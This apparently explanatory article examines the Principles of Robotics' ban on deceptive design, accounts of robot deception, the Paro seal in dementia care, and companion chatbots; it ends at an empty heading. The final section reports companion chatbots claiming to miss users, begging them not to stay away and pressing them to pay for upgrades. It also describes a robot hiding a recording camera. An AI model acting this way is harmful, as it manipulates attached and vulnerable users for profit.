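# When autonomous systems may deceive people, and the robotics principle that protects vulnerable users

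## What the principle says and what counts as deception

The Principles of Robotics are five ethical rules for the people who design, sell and use robots. A group of British roboticists, lawyers, philosophers and artists wrote them in 2010, when robots had begun to move from research laboratories into homes and industry. The fourth, Principle 4, prohibits deceptive designs that exploit vulnerable users and requires that a robot's machine nature be transparent.

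Principle 4 does not ban deception outright. A toy that seems fond of its owner and a military vehicle that drives towards a false destination both mislead somebody. Whether the principle allows them depends on how one interprets it and defines deception.

### How the principles came about

In September 2010 the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) and the Arts and Humanities Research Council, two British public funders of research, held a joint retreat on robotics. Nobody had asked the participants for a document. Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist who took part, recalls in *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics* (2016) that the academics wanted something to show for their time, so the group spent much of the last day writing the rules.

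According to Bryson, the concern with deception came from the participants, who insisted that nobody should deceive users about what robots can do. The EPSRC feared that the British public would reject robots as it had rejected genetically modified food, and its representatives wanted to turn public attention towards the safety of robotics. Bryson says almost all the academics agreed that the greatest moral hazard of robots was their charisma. They had all seen people invest their own identity in machines and become confused about what the machines were, and they thought companies and governments could exploit this confusion.

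The EPSRC put the principles online in 2011. In 2016, a British society for AI research held a workshop in Sheffield to re-examine them. *Ethical principles of robotics* (Prescott and Szollosy, 2017) reports that the participants voted on fourteen proposed changes, adopted nine, and concluded unanimously that the principles needed amending "through a thorough and inclusive process". The principles first appeared in print in April 2017, when the journal *Connection Science* published them as *Principles of robotics* (Boden, Bryson and colleagues, 2017). This version, which people now cite, keeps the 2011 wording with only minor corrections of grammar and consistency, even though the workshop had called for amendments a year earlier.

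By then BS 8611, a guide to the ethical design of robots from the British Standards Institution (BSI), had also incorporated the principles, as Boden and colleagues note. The first edition, BSI's *Robots and robotic devices* (2016), appeared on 30 April 2016. Bryson records that it lists deception, "intentional or unintentional", as a hazard, along with anthropomorphism, the tendency to see human qualities in things. Its entry on deception is broader than Principle 4, because it also covers deception that involves no exploitation or no vulnerable person. The current edition, BSI's *Robots and robotic devices* (2023), replaced the first on 27 March 2023. BSI describes the revision as modest, with updates to one table and two clauses to help users better identify ethical risks. Both editions are guidance and have no legal force of their own. Binding rules on deception came with the European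 Union's AI Act.

The principles are not law. Boden and colleagues call them a living document meant to inform debate. Bryson still counts them as policy because a substantial part of the community they affect agreed to them and because they appeared on government web pages.

The principles address people because the drafters were reacting against Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, which require fictional robots not to harm humans, to obey them and to protect themselves. Boden and colleagues point out that no robot could know all the ways in which a human might come to harm, or understand every order, and that Asimov's own stories depend on loopholes in the laws. Their main complaint is that the laws address robots, when a robot is a tool and the duty to make it behave well lies with whoever designs, sells or uses it. In Robohub's *Thoughts on the EU's draft report on robotics*, one of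 the drafters later called this point fundamental to the whole exercise. When a robot misleads someone, the drafters would therefore hold a designer, seller or operator responsible, and would not accept blaming the robot as a complete answer.

### The wording of Principle 4

The drafters wrote each rule twice, in a semi-legal version and a looser one for a general audience. The semi-legal version of Principle 4 describes robots as "manufactured artefacts". It prohibits robots "designed in a deceptive way to exploit vulnerable users" and requires that "instead" a robot's machine nature be transparent. The general version keeps the description of robots as manufactured artefacts but replaces the rest with a single prohibition: "the illusion of emotions and intent should not be used to exploit vulnerable users".

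The general version of the principle does not require transparency, as the semi-legal version does, and it covers only illusions of emotion and intent, so it would not apply to a robot that exaggerated its medical competence. It is broader in one respect, because it prohibits a use, while the semi-legal version prohibits a kind of design. If a salesman tells a lonely customer that an honestly designed toy will miss her when she goes out, he violates the general version, but it is hard to say that anyone has violated the semi-legal one. Most of the later discussion uses the semi-legal text.

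Boden and colleagues write in their commentary that robot toys may give pleasure, comfort and a form of companionship to people who cannot keep a pet for lack of space, strength, time or money. But once an owner has grown attached to a toy, its manufacturer could falsely claim that it has needs or desires, and the owner or the family would pay to satisfy them. The drafters object to this false claim, but they accept the lifelike behaviour that creates the attachment. They write that it is "permissible and even sometimes desirable" for a robot to give an impression of real intelligence.

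In return, the drafters want anyone who owns or interacts with a robot to have a right to find out what it really is. The commentary says users need a way to "lift the curtain", a reference to *The Wizard of Oz*, in which a fearsome wizard turns out to be an ordinary man working machinery behind a curtain. The drafters had only tentative ideas about how to do this. They wondered whether all robots should carry a visible bar code, and whether an owner, such as a parent buying a robot for a child, should always be able to look up its functions in a register. They also suggested that a searchable licence might both provide this information and meet the requirement in Principle 5 that people be able to find out who is legally responsible for a robot.

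The drafters admitted that this principle was the hardest to express clearly and that they had spent a great deal of time on the wording. In *Vulnerable users*, Collins (2017) splits it into its prohibition and its demand for transparency, and argues that both are fundamentally flawed because nobody has defined "deceptive", "vulnerable" or "machine nature". Sorell and Draper (2017), in *Second thoughts about privacy, safety and deception*, are sceptical about how the principle applies, even though Tom Sorell helped draft it. Sharkey and Sharkey (2020), in *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!*, call it a step in the right direction but want a fuller account of what deception is, when it is wrong and who is responsible for it.

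### What each half leaves open

Collins's split is a useful starting point for reading the principle. A robot breaks the prohibition only if it meets three conditions: its design is deceptive, the design exploits someone, and that person is a vulnerable user.

Much deception falls outside the prohibition. A robot that cheers up a patient by seeming pleased to see him may deceive him, but it is hard to say that it exploits him. A cleaning robot that falsely reports worn brushes so that its owner buys new ones both deceives and exploits her. But if she is a healthy and alert adult, the prohibition covers her only on a broad reading of "vulnerable". The drafters' own example allows that reading. The owner in it is open to exploitation because she has become attached to a toy, which could happen to anyone. But if everyone who can grow fond of a machine or cannot inspect its brushes is vulnerable,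 the word no longer restricts the rule.

The phrase "to exploit" is also ambiguous, since it may refer to the designer's aim or only to the design's effect. A well-meaning designer whose robot exploits users would violate the principle only on the second reading. The word "designed" leaves out whatever an owner or operator does with the robot afterwards. The drafters could have included this, since Principle 2, on compliance with law and privacy, covers how people operate robots as well as how they design them.

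The demand for transparency is broader than the ban on exploitative design because it mentions neither exploitation nor vulnerability, but narrower because it concerns only a robot's machine nature. The commentary supports reading it as a separate duty by granting everyone who owns or interacts with a robot the right to look behind the curtain, although the word "instead" could suggest that transparency is only the cure for exploitative designs. A robot that looks like a filing cabinet and gives false information about a bus timetable complies, since it doesn't hide that it is a machine. It is less clear whether a robot may hide its purpose, because the commentary says only that people should be able to learn "perhaps what it was really manufactured to do".

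Another weakness is that the safeguard in the second half of the principle, being *able* to find out, works least well for the people the first half is meant to protect. A parent can look up a toy in a register, but that doesn't change what the child who plays with it believes. A person with advanced dementia may be unable to use a register or remember what she reads there.

Bryson reports that some roboticists object to transparency because they think certain robots need deception to work, such as those that relieve depression by making people feel less lonely. She treats this as a claim to be tested by experiment. Its supporters would first have to show that only deception triggers emotional engagement, which she thinks unlikely, given how strongly people respond to fictional characters and to objects that plainly cannot think. It would make sense to weigh the benefits of deception against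 its drawbacks only if they succeeded. Others object that the principle rules out robots that are more than ordinary machines. Bryson answers that robots are artefacts by definition, and that if AI ever changed what it means to be a machine, telling users so would satisfy the principle.

Bryson says the principle should prevent, for example, an owner from hiring a house sitter to keep a robot from being lonely. The manufacturer need not profit from this, so the word "exploit" fits her example poorly. She evidently understands the principle as protecting people from investing too much in a machine, which is a wider aim than protecting them from being cheated by its maker.

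### Users, opponents and national security

Under Principle 1, nobody should design robots solely or primarily to kill or harm humans, "except in the interests of national security". According to Bryson, most of the drafters present leaned pacifist and would have preferred a rule without the exception. But armed forces already used robots as weapons, and others persuaded the group that opening with a principle known to be false would make the rest less credible.

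Principle 4 has no such exception. Nor does it mention opponents, meaning people or systems whose aims conflict with those of the robot's operator and who have no claim to the robot's loyalty. Perhaps the prohibition on exploiting users through deception needed no exception, because an enemy commander watching a decoy vehicle is not its user. But the second half of the principle names no beneficiary, and the commentary gives anyone who interacts with a robot the right to find out what it is. Taken literally, that would include the enemy commander. The drafters' examples all involve toys and their owners, and nothing in the commentary suggests that they meant to outlaw camouflage. Still, readers have to infer how the principle applies to military deception, whereas the drafters settled the military case for killing in the text.

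### Deception, lies, hiding and showing

In the broad sense, deceiving someone means causing or maintaining a false belief in that person through words, behaviour or appearance. For example, an unmarried woman who wears a wedding ring so that strangers will think she has a husband deceives them without speaking. People disagree about whether deception must be intentional, and the case of a robot seal for people with dementia will make that disagreement hard to avoid.

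Lying is narrower than deception. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the traditional definition, under which a liar makes a statement to another person, believes it to be false, and intends that person to believe it. A child who knows she has homework but says she has none is lying, but the woman with the ring is not, because wearing a ring is not a statement.

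Under the traditional definition, a lie need not be false. In a story by Jean-Paul Sartre, a prisoner tells his interrogators that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery. He believes this is untrue, but the comrade turns out to be there. By the traditional definition, the prisoner lied. A lie also need not succeed, so the child is lying even if her mother does not believe her. By contrast, the philosopher Thomas Carson, whom Sharkey and Sharkey cite, counts an act as deception only if somebody ends up with a false belief. A truthful statement can also mislead. In an example from the encyclopedia, John asks Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend this week. She replies truthfully that he has been ill for a fortnight, but omits that she went out with him last night. She has not lied, though she has tried to deceive John. This last case matters to designers because a robot could say only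 true things and still leave its user badly misinformed.

Another pair of terms, dissimulation and simulation, comes from military strategy. *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning* (Liu and colleagues, 2021) sets out a theory by the strategists Bell and Whaley, who define deception without moral judgement as "the distortion of perceived reality" and recognise these two ways of producing it. Dissimulation hides what is true, as when a card player keeps the same blank face over every hand. Simulation shows something false, as when the player sighs over a hand he knows to be strong. The two often occur together. *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning in Model-Free Domains* (Lewis and Miller, 2023) describes a commander who hides the troops' real destination by moving them towards a fake one, so that an adversary cannot ambush them on the way to the real one.

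These terms suit machines better than "lying" does, because a lie requires a speaker who believes the statement is false, and people dispute whether robots have beliefs. A path across a map can be ambiguous or misleading whether or not the vehicle following it has beliefs.

### Danaher's three kinds of robotic deception

The philosopher John Danaher runs into the same difficulty in *Robot Betrayal*. Philosophers usually define deception partly by the deceiver's intentions and beliefs. This definition is awkward to apply to robots, because they may deceive people about whether they have intentions and beliefs.

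Danaher therefore adapts an account by two robot ethicists, Alistair Isaac and Will Bridewell, that starts from the expectations people bring to a conversation. Speakers normally expect each other to be truthful, informative and relevant. Isaac and Bridewell hold that a speaker deceives by violating such expectations to serve an ulterior purpose. Danaher extends this from speech to appearance and behaviour. On his definition, a robot deceives when it uses a signal in a way that violates the expectations people usually attach to that signal, most often because the signal is false or misleading. The violation must also serve an ulterior purpose of the robot or a third party.

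The last condition excludes malfunctions. A thermometer robot with a faulty sensor gives false readings, but not to serve an ulterior end. BS 8611 could still cover this case because it includes unintentional deception as a hazard. The last condition can include both machines that learn misleading tactics and machines that carry out their makers' plans.

Danaher then divides robotic deception by what the signal is about. In *external-state deception*, a robot misleads someone about the world outside itself. His example is a diagnostic robot that gives patients a false picture of their health to tempt them into treatment they do not need. He thinks this kind of deception raises no special philosophical issues. If it would be wrong for a doctor to do this, it is wrong for a robot, and if a situation would justify a human in deceiving, it would probably justify a robot too.

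*Superficial-state deception* is deception about the robot itself, which seems to have a feeling or capacity that it lacks. Critics say robots that cry, laugh or express concern for their users deceive people in this way. The drafters' toy, with its supposed needs, is another example.

In *hidden-state deception*, a robot conceals a capacity or goal that it has. Danaher's example, from the legal scholar Margot Kaminski and her colleagues, is a household robot that turns its eyes away from a person while a concealed camera keeps recording. This fits the definition because people expect that someone who looks away has stopped watching, the robot violates that expectation, and the footage serves whoever wanted it. Danaher regards this as the most troubling of the three kinds of deception, and argues that in a companion robot it can amount to betrayal.

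He insists on distinguishing the last two because either can occur without the other. A robot's painted eyes may follow someone even though it has no camera. Another robot may turn its camera eyes away from someone while a second camera keeps filming.

More controversially, Danaher doubts that superficial-state deception usually counts as deception. He argues that nobody can observe another person's feelings directly, so people judge affection by behaviour, and they should judge robots the same way. If a robot behaves affectionately in a rich and consistent way, its users have good grounds to treat the affection as genuine. Painted eyes fail this test because further observation soon shows that the robot cannot tell what anyone is wearing. His claim is about evidence, and he takes no position on what feelings ultimately are. The argument's weakness is that behaviour is not the only evidence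 about a manufactured object. A buyer can know that someone programmed the toy to whimper in order to sell it, whereas nobody designed a dog's whimper for sale. Danaher replies to a related argument, about biological tissue, that ethics should err on the side of inclusion. That may be sound advice about whom to protect from harm, but it does little to help a lonely buyer decide whether to pay for the toy's supposed needs. Sharkey and Sharkey disagree with Danaher, arguing that a robot that creates an illusion of caring deceives people because present robots cannot feel anything.

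Principle 4 covers these three kinds of deception unevenly. Its drafters plainly had superficial-state deception in mind, since the general version names the illusion of emotions, and transparency about machine nature is the natural remedy for it. The commentary brings in hidden-state deception with a "perhaps", and the protection of privacy in Principle 2 also helps cover it. Principle 4 covers external-state deception only where it exploits a vulnerable user, as Danaher's diagnostic robot might.

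### Five questions for comparing cases

Neither the kind of deception nor the wording of Principle 4 determines whether a deception is acceptable. To compare cases as different as a toy and a troop movement, this reference uses five questions of its own: who is misled, about what, for whose benefit, with what consent, and whether they can find out the truth.

Some of these questions have roots in the sources. Asking who is misled distinguishes vulnerable users from ordinary users and from opponents, and asking what they are misled about brings in Danaher's three kinds of deception. The question of who benefits covers exploitation. Danaher names his version of it after Cyrano de Bergerac, who in Edmond Rostand's play writes love letters for another man to send, so that Roxane falls in love with a person who does not exist. Danaher thinks we should ask of any robot whose motives its signals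 really serve. The question of whether people can find out the truth corresponds to the drafters' metaphor of the curtain. Principle 4 leaves out only consent, although people do agree to some deceptions, as the audience at a magic show does.

The answers count heavily against the toy with invented needs. It misleads an attached owner about its inner states, for the manufacturer's profit and without her consent, and whether she can learn the truth depends on a register that the drafters only proposed. The adversary misled by the commander's feint has not consented either, and he learns the truth too late to use it. Yet few people who accept the war would blame the commander for the feint. So the answers cannot simply be added up, and an unfavourable one may count for much less when the person misled is an opponent than when she is a user.

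## A robot seal for people with dementia

Paro is a robot baby seal. Care homes give it to people with dementia to hold and stroke, in the hope that it will calm or cheer them. Principle 4 allows robots that comfort people who cannot keep a pet, so long as anyone who interacts with a robot can find out what it is. Some people who hold Paro cannot find this out, because they can no longer understand or remember that it is a machine.

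### The robot and its users

The Japanese engineer Takanori Shibata invented Paro, which went on sale in Japan in 2005 as a companion for older people. It can turn its head and move its legs and tail. According to *Effectiveness of digital technologies to engage and support the wellbeing of people*, a 2023 review, it makes the sounds of a real seal, recognises voices, responds to words people repeat to it, and has sensors inside its artificial fur. It cries for attention and settles down at night. The designers chose quiet motors, hid the machinery under a thick coat, and made its behaviour hard to predict. In *Emotional wellbeing sealed with deception*, a blog post from a Finnish research project, the writer recalls Paro once tossing its head as suddenly and startlingly as an unfamiliar animal might.

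Live animals are often impractical. Most Australian care homes do not let residents keep pets, and contact with animals can spread disease or harm the animals, as *Evaluating a co-developed pet robot intervention and implementation for residents with dementia* notes. In the United States, therapists use Paro as a medical device.

In *Social Robots for People with Dementia*, Wang, Perugia and colleagues (2025) reviewed 26 studies of how people with dementia respond to social robots, including animal-like ones. Users often believed that the robots had biological, social and mental capacities. Their awareness that a robot was artificial also came and went. Wang and colleagues think that design cues such as simulated breathing, playful movement, and the shape and sound of a familiar animal may encourage the illusion. Because they excluded studies that did not describe how users perceived the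 robot, their review cannot show how common such beliefs are.

It may therefore be impossible to say once and for all whether a particular resident knows that Paro is a robot. She might ask about its batteries in the morning and ask that afternoon whether anyone has fed it.

### What the trials found

In 2013 Hayley Robinson and colleagues published a randomised trial with 40 residents of a care home in New Zealand. Half of them spent time with Paro twice a week for twelve weeks, and the others continued their usual activities. Loneliness fell in the Paro group compared with the control group. Sharkey and Sharkey cite this trial as evidence that robot pets can improve the health and well-being of vulnerable users. But the trial was small, and only some of the residents had dementia.

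The benefit did not extend to depression. *How do “robopets” impact the health and well‐being of residents*, a 2019 review, combined Robinson's results with those of three other trials and found a standardised mean difference of 0.09 between Paro and usual care (95% confidence interval −0.21 to 0.39). This measure divides the gap between two groups' average scores by the spread of the individual scores. A value of 0.09 is tiny, and the interval includes zero.

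Wendy Moyle and colleagues ran a much larger trial in Queensland, Australia, with 415 residents with dementia in 28 care homes. They randomly assigned each home to Paro, a plush toy (a Paro with its robotic functions switched off), or usual care. Residents in the two seal groups had a seal for 15 minutes on three afternoons a week, for ten weeks.

The team reported its main results in 2017. On video, residents with Paro showed more pleasure and less agitation than residents with usual care, but a standard agitation questionnaire showed no difference between the groups. Paro's only clear advantage over the switched-off seal was that residents talked more and looked at Paro more.

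Moyle's team also used armbands to measure how much residents moved. *Effectiveness of Companion Robot Care for Dementia*, a 2021 meta-analysis, lists daytime measurements for 67 residents with Paro, 55 with the toy and 53 with usual care. Paro was associated with greater reductions in steps by day and by night, and in daytime physical activity. Fewer steps at night may mean that a resident is resting instead of pacing, but the daytime reduction is harder to interpret because sitting still with a robot is not obviously good for a frail person.

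The 2019 review also pooled results on agitation from Moyle's trial and one other. Compared with usual care, Paro reduced agitation by a standardised mean difference of 0.32, with a confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.61. The true effect could be moderate or close to zero. Results on sleep are weaker. *Pharmacological and Non-Pharmacological Interventions to Improve Sleep in People with Cognitive Impairment*, a meta-analysis from 2025, covers four trials of Paro in nursing homes, only one of which found a significant improvement in night-time sleep.

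Shibata himself worked on a recent trial in Japanese group homes, described in *An RCT assessing the effects of varying exposure times* (Inoue, Kono and colleagues, 2025). Paro sat on a table in a communal area for an hour at a time, once a week in some homes and three times a week in others. *A Randomized Trial Using PARO with Minimal Caregiver Involvement on Older Adults* gives results for 85 residents of six homes. The burden on carers fell significantly in the homes that used Paro three times a week. The difference in the severity of residents' symptoms was not statistically significant (p = 0.068). Because every home used Paro, the trial cannot show how residents would have fared without it.

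It is still unclear whether Paro's lifelike behaviour is what helps. *From Social Robotics to Ecological Cognitive Care*, a December 2025 review of sixteen systematic reviews, found that they consistently compared robots with usual care. But a resident who receives Paro also gets something soft to hold, a break in her routine and, usually, contact with the person who brings it. These comparisons cannot separate their effects from those of the robot's movements and cries. Moyle's comparison with a switched-off seal can, and it suggests that lifelike behaviour holds people's attention but may do little more for their mood than an inactive seal does. A small pilot study that compared a robot cat with a plush toy also found no significant effect on agitation.

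Replacing Paro with a plush toy might not avoid deception, however. Some people with dementia believe that an ordinary doll is a real baby, so a motionless seal might mislead them too. To learn whether comfort depends on a false belief, researchers would have to record whether each resident thought the seal was alive, then compare how much comfort the two groups got from it.

The 2023 review describes a ten-week programme in which people with less cognitive impairment and less agitation gained more from Paro than others did. This is some indirect evidence that Paro does not work by fooling people, because if it did, one would expect those least able to recognise a machine to gain the most. But people with milder dementia may find it easier to take part in any activity. The review also describes group sessions, led by trained nurses, in which people with severe dementia kept a stable quality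 of life and took less psychotropic medication.

### Whether Paro deceives anyone

Suppose a resident with advanced dementia believes Paro is a living animal. When someone explains that it is a robot, she does not understand, or she forgets within minutes.

According to Sharkey and Sharkey, Sorell and Draper hold that deception requires "the intentional creation of false beliefs", and that the false belief must be that the robot is a real human or animal. They think Paro deceives nobody, since it can comfort people without anyone intending them to believe it is a real seal.

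Sharkey and Sharkey reject both requirements. They accept that Paro's manufacturers wanted to remind people of a pet and relieve their stress, and did not want anyone to believe it was a real seal. But they argue that if Paro's appearance and behaviour create an illusion of sentience or thought, the user is deceived even if nobody intended it. A user who knows that Paro is a robot but believes that it cares about her would also count as deceived.

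They support this with examples from nature. Birds avoid the edible viceroy butterfly because it has the markings of the monarch, which they recognise as inedible. The viceroy does not intend to deceive, and its markings are a product of evolution. The philosophers Don Fallis and Peter Lewis call this "functional deception".

In doll therapy, carers give baby dolls to people with dementia to stimulate memories of parenthood and start conversations. Manufacturers designed the dolls as children's toys, but many people come to believe their doll is a real baby. Some try to feed it, or give up their own bed so it can sleep well. Sharkey and Sharkey regard this as unintentional deception.

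The butterfly supports their case better than the doll does. The viceroy's markings persist because they mislead birds, so misleading is part of what the markings are for. Nobody designed the doll to mislead adults, and one could say that its owner is mistaken but not deceived, like a walker who takes a stick for a snake.

Paro falls between the two, but closer to the butterfly. Its designers made it resemble an animal so that people would respond to it as they would to an animal. The resident's false belief is an extreme form of the response they wanted, so it is reasonable to say that Paro deceives her, even if its designers would have preferred her to know the truth.

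Sharkey and Sharkey hold developers and sellers partly responsible for harmful deceptions that they should have foreseen. They cite the philosopher Andreas Matthias, who argues that a deception can be "foreseen but not intended". Researchers have documented false beliefs about dolls and robots often enough that a manufacturer of robot pets for dementia care could hardly claim not to have foreseen them.

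Carers may have intentions that Paro's makers did not. If a nurse knows that a resident thinks Paro is alive and asks the resident to look after it for the afternoon, the nurse is deliberately maintaining a false belief. This could count as deception even on Sorell and Draper's view that deception requires intention, though the nurse would be responsible rather than the designer.

Collins doubts that Principle 4 correctly describes what robots are or how people relate to them, and thinks its undefined terms make it misleading. According to Sharkey and Sharkey, she also argues that developers of animal-like robots do not intend to convince users that the robots are alive. Her doctoral thesis, *Towards Robot-Assisted Therapy* (Collins, 2016), shows why she might find a plain reference to "machine nature" inadequate. To understand people's relationships with robots, she compares them with the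 bonds people form with other people, animals and objects. She found that time with Paro increased users' "felt security", a measure of well-being, and that stroking the robot and other intimate contact increased felt security further.

Prescott (2017), in *Robots are not just tools*, also observes that the principles rest on claims about what robots are, such as tools, products and manufactured artefacts. These claims may all be true and still leave out what a robot means to the person who strokes it.

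This criticism weakens the principle less in the resident's case than in most others. She is vulnerable by any reasonable definition. She falsely believes that a machine is an animal, which is a mistake about exactly what the principle means by machine nature. Paro is not a seal, however closely her bond with it resembles a bond with a pet. Of Collins's three undefined terms, only "deceptive" remains in serious dispute.

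### Whether the deception is wrong

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2002 that the self-deception in an imaginary relationship with a robot is wrong in itself. In Sharkey and Sharkey's summary, he thinks it violates a duty to see the world as it is, and that people who design and make robots that encourage such self-deception act unethically.

This duty does not seem to apply to the resident, since she cannot see Paro as it is and people do not have a duty to do what they cannot do. It even seems wrong to call her belief self-deception, because she does not grasp the truth and so cannot be avoiding it. The remaining objection is Sparrow's charge against the makers. But taking Paro away would not give the resident an accurate view of the world, and she may have many other false beliefs that cause her more distress.

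Sparrow's argument is stronger when someone's awareness comes and goes. A man with early dementia may still recognise on most days that Paro is a robot, and being able to do so may matter to him. If staff constantly treat Paro as a living animal, they could weaken that understanding. Wang and colleagues mention a related concern, that an emotional relationship with a robot could disconnect a person from reality.

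Sorell and Draper, as Sharkey and Sharkey describe them, think that deception by robots is wrong only if the deceiver wants to manipulate someone for the deceiver's own ends. By this standard, a nurse who uses Paro to calm a frightened resident does nothing wrong, but a manager who uses it to keep residents quiet so that the home can employ fewer staff probably does. Yet the resident's experience might be the same in both cases, and a manager may have both motives. The clearest benefit in the Japanese trial was to the carers, which shows how easily the two motives mix.

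Sharkey and Sharkey therefore judge a deception by its likely effects on individuals and society, whatever the deceiver's intentions. They accept that some deceptions are harmless fun and others do people good. They worry that a vulnerable adult with a robot pet might neglect other people in favour of the robot or become anxious about it, and that relatives might visit less because they believe the robot meets her need for company. Wang and colleagues add that she might grieve when it breaks or when someone takes it away.

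This test applies well to the resident because it does not depend on what she can understand. But there is little evidence about these harms. In a doctoral thesis on social robots, Anouk Van Maris found that emotional deception and attachment may have occurred but had little impact on users. That is mildly reassuring, but the thesis was not specifically about Paro. Scales for agitation and depression do not measure whether a daughter now visits once a month instead of every week.

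Such evidence is scarce, and Sharkey and Sharkey want manufacturers and sellers to bear the burden of proof, as pharmaceutical companies do. They suggest that sensitive uses of robots, such as the care of babies, young children and vulnerable older people, could be prohibited by default until there is convincing evidence that these uses improve well-being. Makers would also have to show that a robot does not cause psychological harm or infringe human rights. A quality mark could show that a product had passed ethical checks.

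This proposal would be hard to apply to Paro. Although researchers have studied the robot in several randomised trials, it might fail a strict reading of the rule because the benefits are modest and the trials provide little evidence about lost human contact. Prohibiting Paro could also lead homes to rely more on sedatives. If the makers must supply the evidence, regulators would have to decide how far to trust trials in which the inventor took part. A fairer rule might let homes use Paro while requiring its makers to pay for independent studies of visits, staff time and distress when the robot is taken away.

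A stricter objection is that the harm test gives the truth no weight of its own. A false belief that made the resident happier and did her no harm would pass the test, but some people would still feel that the staff had treated her with less respect than they owed her. Sharkey and Sharkey could perhaps meet this objection by including dignity among the rights that a robot must not infringe, but then researchers could no longer measure harm in a trial.

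The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh, whose work Sharkey and Sharkey discuss, compares technological illusions to magic shows. In his view, designers, users and machines create the illusion together. People watching a magician know there is a trick, and they can enjoy it while trying to work out how it is done. Someone who knows Paro is a robot and talks to it anyway is taking part in this kind of performance.

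The resident is not a willing audience, because she does not know that there is a performance. Sharkey and Sharkey make the same point about naive audiences, such as young children and older people with cognitive limitations. The comparison works better for people whose awareness shifts. They may begin by playing along and later lose track of the pretence, so a carer would need to notice when this happens.

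If Danaher's view, ethical behaviourism, is correct, a simulated feeling is not usually a deception, and much of the problem disappears. Danaher contrasts this view with that of Sherry Turkle, who studies people's relationships with technology and writes that "simulated love is never love".

But ethical behaviourism does not apply to the resident's belief that Paro is an animal. Danaher's argument is about feelings, whereas people can check whether something is an animal. Paro does not eat or grow, and it has motors under its fur. An observer would discover within a few days that it was not a seal. The resident cannot make this check or remember its result, so the behavioural evidence that is supposed to protect users from error does not protect her. Danaher's view could at most defend her belief that Paro enjoys being stroked, and Paro's limited behaviour is weak evidence even for that.

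Luisa Damiano and Paul Dumouchel, whom Danaher discusses, offer a defence that may suit severe dementia better. They argue that emotional cues trigger immediate reactions, which help people coordinate without theorising about each other's minds. If so, a person may respond to Paro's cry without believing anything false. This may be true of someone who simply relaxes when she feels a warm weight on her lap.

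Wang and colleagues draw nearly the opposite conclusion from the same kind of reaction. By their definition, robotic deception occurs when fast, automatic thinking dominates slower, analytical thinking and leads a person to misinterpret a robot's artificial nature. An automatic reaction alone is therefore not deception. A resident who smiles at Paro's cry hasn't necessarily misinterpreted what Paro is, but one who tries to feed Paro has formed a false belief.

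### What the five questions show

The resident is the person most obviously misled, since she believes that Paro is alive and has feelings. Her relatives may be misled too. If they see her happy with the seal and conclude that she has all the company she needs, they have overestimated what the robot can do, although unlike her they can correct the mistake.

Paro's deception can benefit the resident, unlike that of the toy with invented needs. It can also make carers' work easier, which is acceptable if they use the time they save to look after people. But if a home replaces human company with Paro to save money, the resident is harmed by an illusion she cannot detect, and the word "exploit" in Principle 4 begins to apply.

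If the resident learns that the seal is a robot, she will not remember it. Matthias Scheutz, a robotics researcher, suggested that the law should require robots to remind users continually that they are machines without emotions. Sharkey and Sharkey doubt that this would prevent attachment, and think it might interfere with the comfort a robot pet provides. The reminders could even harm the resident, because each one might come as news to her that her animal was not real.

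Disclosing facts about the robot still does some good, because other people can use them on her behalf. Her son could use the register that the drafters proposed to find out whether the robot records conversations, what it costs to maintain and what the trials found. This would help protect her from exploitation by the maker. And if she asks in a lucid moment whether Paro is real, she has a claim to an honest answer, even if she will not remember it. The staff can give her one only if they know the answer and are willing to say it.

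Consent is the hardest of the five questions because the resident can't agree to a deception she doesn't understand. Staff can respect her refusal if she pushes Paro away, but reaching for it shows only that she likes it, not that she consents to being misled. According to Wang and colleagues, discussions of deception in dementia care usually let caregivers decide what is ethical without asking the person with dementia. In the few studies that did ask, people with dementia judged a deception by whether it was in the person's best interest.

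Asking soon after diagnosis would help, because the person can still say whether she would want a robot pet later and whether she would mind believing it was alive. Her answer would not bind her in every mood, but it would guide her family better than their own preferences alone.

Without such an answer, a relative with the authority to decide for her can agree to Paro as part of her care, much as he might agree to music therapy. He may use this authority only for her benefit. In England and Wales, for example, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 requires anyone who decides for an adult without capacity to act in her best interests and to consider her past and present wishes. A son could reasonably agree to an hour with Paro that calms his mother, if staff watch how she responds and stop if it upsets her. He could not use the same authority to replace his own visits with the robot, because that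 would mainly benefit him.

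## Companion chatbots that exploit attachment

Companion chatbots closely resemble the toy with invented needs that caused concern when Principle 4 was drafted. They hold long, personal conversations in the character of a friend or partner, and some claim to need the user or beg the user not to leave. Unlike the care-home resident with Paro, most users can understand and remember that they are talking to a machine.

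A chatbot has no body, so principles written for robots do not strictly cover it. But the reasons behind them still apply, since a company designs the chatbot, decides how it presents itself, and earns money when people grow fond of it.

### How attachment becomes revenue

A companion chatbot starts with a persona. Replika, one of the best-known companion apps, advertises "the AI companion who cares", while Character.AI offers millions of characters made by its users. Muldoon and Parke (2025) note in *Cruel companionship* that these services often add humanlike avatars and personalities that users can customise. The language model behind the persona writes fluently in the first person, so the character can say it loves or misses someone.

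Memory and constant availability make the persona more convincing. A companion can ask how yesterday's job interview went and reply at three in the morning. The American Institute for Boys and Men (AIBM, 2025) warns that persistent memory, high responsiveness, and other features that make companions feel supportive may also crowd out relationships with people.

Users then grow attached. Julian De Freitas, who studies consumer psychology at Harvard Business School, argues that they show the four signs psychologists use to recognise attachment. They want to stay close to the companion, feel distress when they lose it, turn to it for comfort, and draw enough security from it to cope elsewhere. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Attachment Science Behind AI Companions* summarises his evidence. One of the studies he relies on had only 14 participants. In another, Replika users rated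 themselves closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member. The Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) reports his earlier finding that about half of Replika's users had a romantic relationship with their companion.

Such attachment gives the company power over the user. In 2023 Replika removed its chatbots' ability to hold erotic conversations. The outcry was so severe that the company posted information about suicide prevention (Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues, *Knowledge Isn't Power*, 2025). It eventually restored the feature for existing users.

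A company that runs a companion chatbot earns money from advertising, subscriptions or in-app purchases, and earns more when people stay longer. A companion that seems to have feelings can make a user feel responsible for them, so leaving seems unkind. Some Replika chatbots have also pressed users to pay for upgrades and exclusive interactions. The drafters' complaint applies most clearly to this pressure to pay, because a company could offer a warm persona with a good memory without using it against anyone.

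### What the apps reply when users say goodbye

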